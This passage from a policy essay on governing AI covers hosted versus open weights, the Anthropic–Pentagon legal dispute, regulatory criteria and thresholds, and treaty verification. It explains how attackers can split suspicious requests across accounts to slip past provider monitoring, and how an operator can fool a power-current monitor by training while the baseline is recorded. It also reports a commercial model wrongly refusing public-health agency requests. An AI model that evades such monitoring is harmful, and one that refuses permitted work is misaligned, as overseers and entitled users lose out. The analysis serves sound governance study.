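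A developer can also supply a copy of its model for the customer's own secure network, which falls between hosting the model and publishing it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes such an arrangement in the lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's requests to Claude, and it cannot alter or shut down a model it has delivered. A monitor in the military version scores requests for risk, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic never sees the scores. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before use.

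| | Hosted by the developer | Installed for one customer | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the requests | developer | customer | each user |
| Can the developer stop a user? | yes | no, but it can withhold the next version | no |
| Can users remove the safeguards? | only by tricking the model | if they control the weights | yes |
| What limits use | technical controls and terms of service | contract | law and licence terms that are hard to enforce |

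Controlling AI through hosting has drawbacks for customers. A hospital or law firm may not want an outside company to examine its requests, and customers can lose the service through no fault of their own, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

### Should governments control open weights?

The main argument for control is that publication is irreversible. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are public, though he thinks export controls can still work at the right points in the chain. Users can easily remove a published model's safeguards. The model may also become more dangerous later, as people find better tools and ways to fine-tune it, so a test before release measures only what testers could get it to do at that time.

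Opponents point to what users would lose. If they have the weights on their own computers, a hospital can keep patient records in the building, a researcher can examine how the model works, and a small company doesn't depend on a supplier that might raise its prices or close. Organisations that ran an open model in June could keep using it when Fable and Mythos went offline because of the government's letter.

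They also doubt that controls in one country would achieve much. If the US government stopped American developers from publishing weights, attackers could download Chinese ones such as GLM-5.3. This is a strong objection to restricting models no better than those already public, but a weaker one to restricting a model well ahead of them. Even a lead as short as Mythos Preview's gives defenders time to repair software, so a temporary restriction on the leading model could be worthwhile, although a permanent ban would soon be pointless.

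The strongest legal objection in the United States concerns free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. The encryption cases support both sides. The 1999 ruling against the Commerce Department treated source code as expression, but the court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A third, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), accepted that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did.

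Weights are more like the DVD program than like source code. Nobody reads weights to learn what the developer thinks, although researchers do study them to find out how models work. If courts followed *Corley*, they would ask whether a restriction covers much more speech than it needs to. A rule against publishing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would probably fare worse under that test than a rule limited to models with a proven dangerous ability.

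A requirement to get permission before publishing would face a further legal obstacle, because American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to stop a film, to go to court themselves and prove their case. A licensing office for model weights could follow the same rules, but they would be hard to reconcile with a classified threshold.

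### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Suppliers can also draw a line in their terms of sale. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

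In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

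Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the first announcements, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026).

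The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight, and that no supplier should hold a veto. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He said that its leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them for permission if it needed an exception, and that one executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what they may do.

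Anthropic said that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, said it had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help move the work to another supplier.

The courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and was relying on its distrust of the company.

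Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. CCIA, a technology industry association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what might make them a supply chain risk.

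On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary, lists the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so only one of the two designations stands.

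Little in the record suggests that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle, since the company has no access to the delivered model. But the judges' concern about constrained models does not depend entirely on such access, because training can make a model refuse some requests, and those refusals remain in the delivered weights. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The Pentagon can test a model for such refusals before using it, though no test covers every request.

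Both courts ruled on how far the government may go against a supplier that refuses, and neither had to decide whether AI should run autonomous weapons. Lin accepted in the order that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, so a contract alone can achieve little. Anthropic's terms bound only those who used its model, and the company could not have detected a breach. Contract terms can keep one developer's product out of a use the developer considers unsafe, but a limit on what the armed forces do has to come from law.

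### False purposes, front companies and leaked files

Purpose is easy to misstate and can change after the sale. The drug-discovery software that proposed nerve agents had a medical purpose until its owners reversed its search criteria. A licence that depends on purpose therefore needs a way to detect changes, which is why the chip rule also covers later changes in use.

Tests of the user fail when a customer hides behind a false name, as Chinese developers reportedly did to reach American models. Extra accounts also weaken monitoring. Suppose an attack takes 100 suspicious requests, and the provider notices each with a probability of 5%. The chance that a single account gets through all 100 unnoticed is

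0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

If the attacker spreads the requests over 20 accounts, five to each, every account has a 77% chance of going undetected. The provider closes four or five of them on average, and the attacker repeats the lost work from new ones. Monitoring works much better if the provider can tell that the accounts belong to the same attacker, for example from their payment details.

Control over access lasts only as long as the weights stay secret. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. A two-terabyte model takes less than half an hour to copy over a 10 Gbps connection.

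The three tests also suit the four cases differently.

| System | Purpose | User | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone network | clear once it is on an armed drone, unclear for a separate guidance module | can restrict foreign buyers, but the parts are cheap and common | of little use, since the software has to be on the drone |
| Targeting software | clear | few buyers, nearly all of them governments | runs on the army's own network, out of the supplier's sight |
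| Language model | visible only in individual requests | millions of customers, hard to check thoroughly | strong while hosted, lost on publication |
| Design model | visible mainly when someone makes the substance | laboratories are fairly easy to check | strong while hosted, but many such models are open |

### Leaving ordinary use alone

Despite these weaknesses, rules about purpose or users have an advantage over a compute threshold, which burdens every harmless system above it. They can leave most of those systems alone, and they needn't change when models improve. Under such rules, the bank's engineers can keep the model that finds flaws in their software, the shopping site can keep its rented chips, and the film studio can buy its camera module without a licence.

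Rules based on purpose, user and access work best on organisations with something to lose. A cloud company that ignores the chip rule could lose its supply of chips, and a manufacturer that sells to a front company could be prosecuted, so both have reason to check their customers. Much of the trade in advanced chips and hosted models passes through companies like these. But a thief who has already downloaded a capable model needs nothing more from them.

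## Combining the criteria and checking compliance

No single criterion covers all four test cases. In the table, "caught" means a rule based on the criterion would clearly apply to the system as people usually build and use it, and "missed" means the rule clearly would not apply. "Unclear" means the result depends on the wording of the rule or facts officials may not have.

| Criterion | Drone network | Targeting software | Language model | Design model |
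|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | missed | unclear | caught | missed |
| Model size | missed | unclear | unclear | missed |
| Tested capability | missed | missed | caught | unclear |
| Training data | unclear | unclear | missed | caught |
| Role in the use of force | unclear | unclear | missed | missed |
| Purpose | caught | caught | unclear | unclear |
| User | unclear | caught | unclear | unclear |
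| Access | missed | missed | unclear | unclear |

Some of these results are surprising. The text agreed in Geneva leaves out an armed drone that only follows a vehicle its pilot has marked, though such a drone is obviously a weapon. Compute gives an unclear result for targeting software because the software may be a small classifier or contain a huge language model, as Maven reportedly did. The design model falls below the compute thresholds for the most capable models, and only President Biden's lower threshold for biological models would have covered it. A rule about training data would cover a design model trained on data from dangerous viruses, but Maiwald and colleagues found that a user could cheaply add the same data to an exempt model in private.

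Purpose, tested capability and training data together catch every system at least once. Model size catches nothing that compute misses.

### A layered rule

A layered rule applies easy tests first and more demanding ones only to the systems that remain. Suppose a company plans a large general-purpose model. Before training, it estimates how much compute it will use. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company must tell the regulator and protect the weights from theft. After training, testers measure the model's dangerous abilities with the safeguards off. If they find none, the company has no further duties, however much the model cost. If they find some, the company may run the model on its own computers for customers it has checked, but may not publish the weights.

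Specialised models need separate criteria because most will never reach the compute threshold. A biological model could be covered because it was trained on hazardous data, and a military system because it chooses or recommends targets. Rules on use apply to everyone, including someone who downloaded a model years ago.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a more formal version with three tiers. Anyone could download a model in the lowest tier, and nobody could download one in the highest. A system's tier depends on its capability, autonomy, field of use, and declared purpose and safety record. If these point to different tiers, the highest applies, so a developer can't move a powerful model to a lower tier by declaring that it is for schools.

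This design would put the drone network in the top tier despite its small size, because defence counts as a high-consequence field. But aviation counts as one too, so a small program that schedules an airline's repairs might also end up in the top tier.

Letting any one test decide also adds up the tests' mistakes. If each of four tests wrongly flags 5% of harmless systems, independently of the others, the share with at least one flag is

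1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

A rule that applied only to systems flagged by all four tests would exempt almost every harmless system. But if each test flags 70% of dangerous systems, independently of the others, all four would flag only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of them. It is reasonable to require reporting after a single flag, but a ban should require more.

### What a compute filter saves and what it misses

Using a compute filter to decide which models to test saves money, but testing cannot catch dangerous models that the filter exempts. As an example with invented figures, suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 20 of them dangerous. A full evaluation costs $500,000 per model and detects 80% of the dangerous models tested.

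| Compute filter | Models tested | Dangerous models among them | Found | Missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 4 | $500 million |
| Low threshold | 200 | 15 | 12 | 8 | $100 million |
| High threshold | 30 | 10 | 8 | 12 | $15 million |

Lowering the threshold costs $85 million and finds four more dangerous models, at about $21 million per model. Removing the threshold finds another four, at $100 million per model.

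A cheap automatic test might do better than a lower threshold. Suppose the regulator keeps the high threshold and runs a $5,000 test on each of the other 970 models, for about $5 million. The test flags 40 of them, including five of the ten dangerous ones. Full evaluations of those 40 cost $20 million and confirm four as dangerous. Including the models above the threshold, the regulator has found 12 dangerous models for about $40 million, as many as the low threshold finds for $100 million. However, somebody has to be able to run the test on all 970 models, which is easy for published weights and harder for a small company's private model.

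### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating AI companies instead of individual models. Its sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier. The duties could range from regular disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power stations face.

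Developers constantly retrain, combine and adapt their models, so a law that attaches duties to each new model has to define "new". Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company could instead report at fixed intervals on the dangerous abilities it has found in anything it trains, stores or sells. The law could also cover dangers that no single model contains, such as the theft of a valuable training method, or a company's models being dangerous only in combination, as an agent and a biological tool can be.

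Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to using dangerous capability as the trigger for regulation. A developer that found such a capability would face new duties, so it would have a reason not to look for one. A trigger based on annual spending creates no such incentive, and spending changes more slowly than models do. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways of treating firms under common control as one.

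Ball and Ramakrishnan are also skeptical of regulating uses of AI. A Texas bill from 2025 would have required many businesses to write impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the ad.

The approach is weak against small actors. At the rental prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, so a company could train one such model a year and stay well below $1 billion. The law would also not cover most makers of drone guidance modules, university biology groups and anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and admit they have no very good answer for that case. They favour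 heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty. Such spread was mostly a future worry when they wrote, but by September 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can build complete cyberattacks.

A related idea is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering one. Members could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the courts. The body might update its tests faster than a legislature could, but it would also leave out developers below the frontier.

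### What rival states could count

A government can order its own companies, but not those of a rival country, to open their records. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes three things an inspector might check: where a chip is, who is using it, and what they are using it for. The location is the easiest of these to check, and the purpose is the hardest.

Inspectors could start by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) considers this possible almost immediately if there is an agreement to let the inspectors in. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. Tracking new chips is also fairly practical, because one company makes the most advanced lithography machines and only three make the high-speed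 memory that AI chips need.

Finding chips that a state has hidden is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI's estimates that there are 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and that public information links 15.7 million of them to an owner. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

Satellites help only with large sites. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of the sites with an estimate of what each site could train in 290 days, assuming the chip speeds used in the earlier cost estimates.

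| Chips, in Nvidia H100 equivalents | Power | Visible from outside | Training in 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | large cooling equipment, unusual for the size of the building | 10²⁶ operations |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | ordinary air conditioning; fits in a 12-metre container | 10²⁴ |

So a limit of 10²⁶ operations is about the lowest that satellites could help enforce. To enforce a limit of 10²⁴, inspectors might have to find a single shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one openly published analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state trying to conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed, though the upper end would be difficult.

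Capability tests require access to the model, which a rival would be reluctant to give. A Lawfare article describes cryptographic methods that let one side run an agreed test on its own private model and prove the result without revealing the model. The proof would cover only the model tested, so a state could submit a weak model and keep a stronger one elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore still have to account for the chips.

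Outsiders can see almost nothing of an AI system's purpose or software updates, as Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts. Treaty inspectors could verify the number of chips in a military data centre and still not know whether the chips train a translation program or a target detector.

### Watching the chips at work

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technology, some of them with existing hardware. Ansari, who surveyed 20 hardware methods, is more cautious. Physical inspections, power monitoring and export controls are ready for use, but the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. These include tamper-resistant counters on each chip, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, and remote off-switches. According to one estimate Ansari cites, leading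 chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and widespread use would take another four years.

Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals. A state with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but it could hardly do this by hand to thousands. A backdoor inserted at the factory is a more serious threat because it could affect every chip in a production run.

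Sensors outside the chip can be used without waiting for new hardware. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a sensor on the cable that powers an Nvidia H200 chip. The operator had declared that the chip would only run a finished model or sit idle. A program learned the current's pattern during this permitted use and raised an alarm when it changed. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a longer test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, usually within about three seconds.

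The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed one kind of disguised training completely and gave no sign of a problem. An operator could therefore cheat by secretly training while the inspectors make their recording. Kimpson also describes two other 2026 studies, whose methods distinguished training from other work with 97% and 98% accuracy. Both methods did much worse against some new disguises, in one case catching only 43%.

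These tests used single chips or small systems, but a data centre has thousands of chips. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 separate monitors would raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine the signals, which should help, because a large training run changes the current in many chips at once.

Other researchers propose also checking the network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record what enters and leaves a cluster, so that both sides could check it later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines six layers of verification, including features on the chip, equipment outside it and information from staff. With several layers, a whistleblower might still expose someone who fooled the sensor measuring electrical current.

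Monitoring inference is harder, especially when a state runs the model itself. Inspectors would have to learn what users ask a model, which raises privacy problems that counting chips does not. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), automatic checks on what users request would give high confidence only if they covered nearly all the relevant clusters, because running a model takes so few chips. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model compressed to one byte per parameter.

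### Treaties with very low limits

Several groups have drafted treaties that would cap AI training worldwide. They mainly want to prevent superintelligence, but a cap on all large models would also stop some new weapon-capable ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in four proposals: a MIRI draft, *Building the Pause Button*, *A Narrow Path*, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023).

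| Proposal | Monitoring or licence above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²² | 10²⁴ |
| *Building the Pause Button* | none given | 10²⁵ |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |

The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and nobody could add more than 10²³ operations of training to an existing model. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities.

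These limits are far below current practice. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues write that they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system", but that nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. They chose a low limit to allow for better training methods.

They accept that the limit would stop many harmless models, because they think the alternative could be extinction. In the earlier formula for weighing a rule's burdens, extinction makes H so large that even a tiny chance of danger justifies a heavy burden. To reduce that burden, they would let people keep using existing models and allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

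The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let a small cluster train a capable model much faster. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If better methods cut the number of operations needed threefold each year, then after three years the same cluster could train an equally capable model in a little over two months. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable, and would allow only approved techniques in monitored training runs.

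Even this limit would miss much of the AI that can be used as a weapon. Training the drone's detector takes about 3,700 times less computation than the monitoring threshold, and language models that already write exploits would stay in use. Yet the ban would cover a new model like the largest Evo 2, unless officials granted it a medical exception.

The main technical objection is that enforcement would be difficult. A developer could hide a container of chips or split up the training. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents, using ordinary internet connections. The same survey cites a RAND analysis, according to which a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open language model, as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations each. The MIRI draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are,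 but inspectors would first have to discover that the chips were working together.

Critics also fear the powers such a treaty would give governments to track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would concentrate power far more. States that import their chips also worry that remote off-switches would give chip-making countries leverage over everyone else's computing.

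Timing also makes compliance harder to check. Scher and colleagues want to stop training before anyone produces a dangerous model, because afterwards inspectors would have to control inference too. Models that are dangerous for cyberattacks have probably already been trained. Inspectors would also have to keep changing their methods. Uppsala University (2026) notes that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules from 1997 still largely work.

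Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign such an agreement. However, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI companies asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo sells verification hardware, so it has an interest in the idea.

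Deciding how much checking is enough takes political judgement as well as better sensors. War on the Rocks cites the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, where the number of inspections each side proposed reflected a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban and left out underground tests, which needed the most intrusive inspections. An AI treaty could make a similar compromise by limiting training in large data centres, where inspectors can count the chips, and leaving small clusters to national law.
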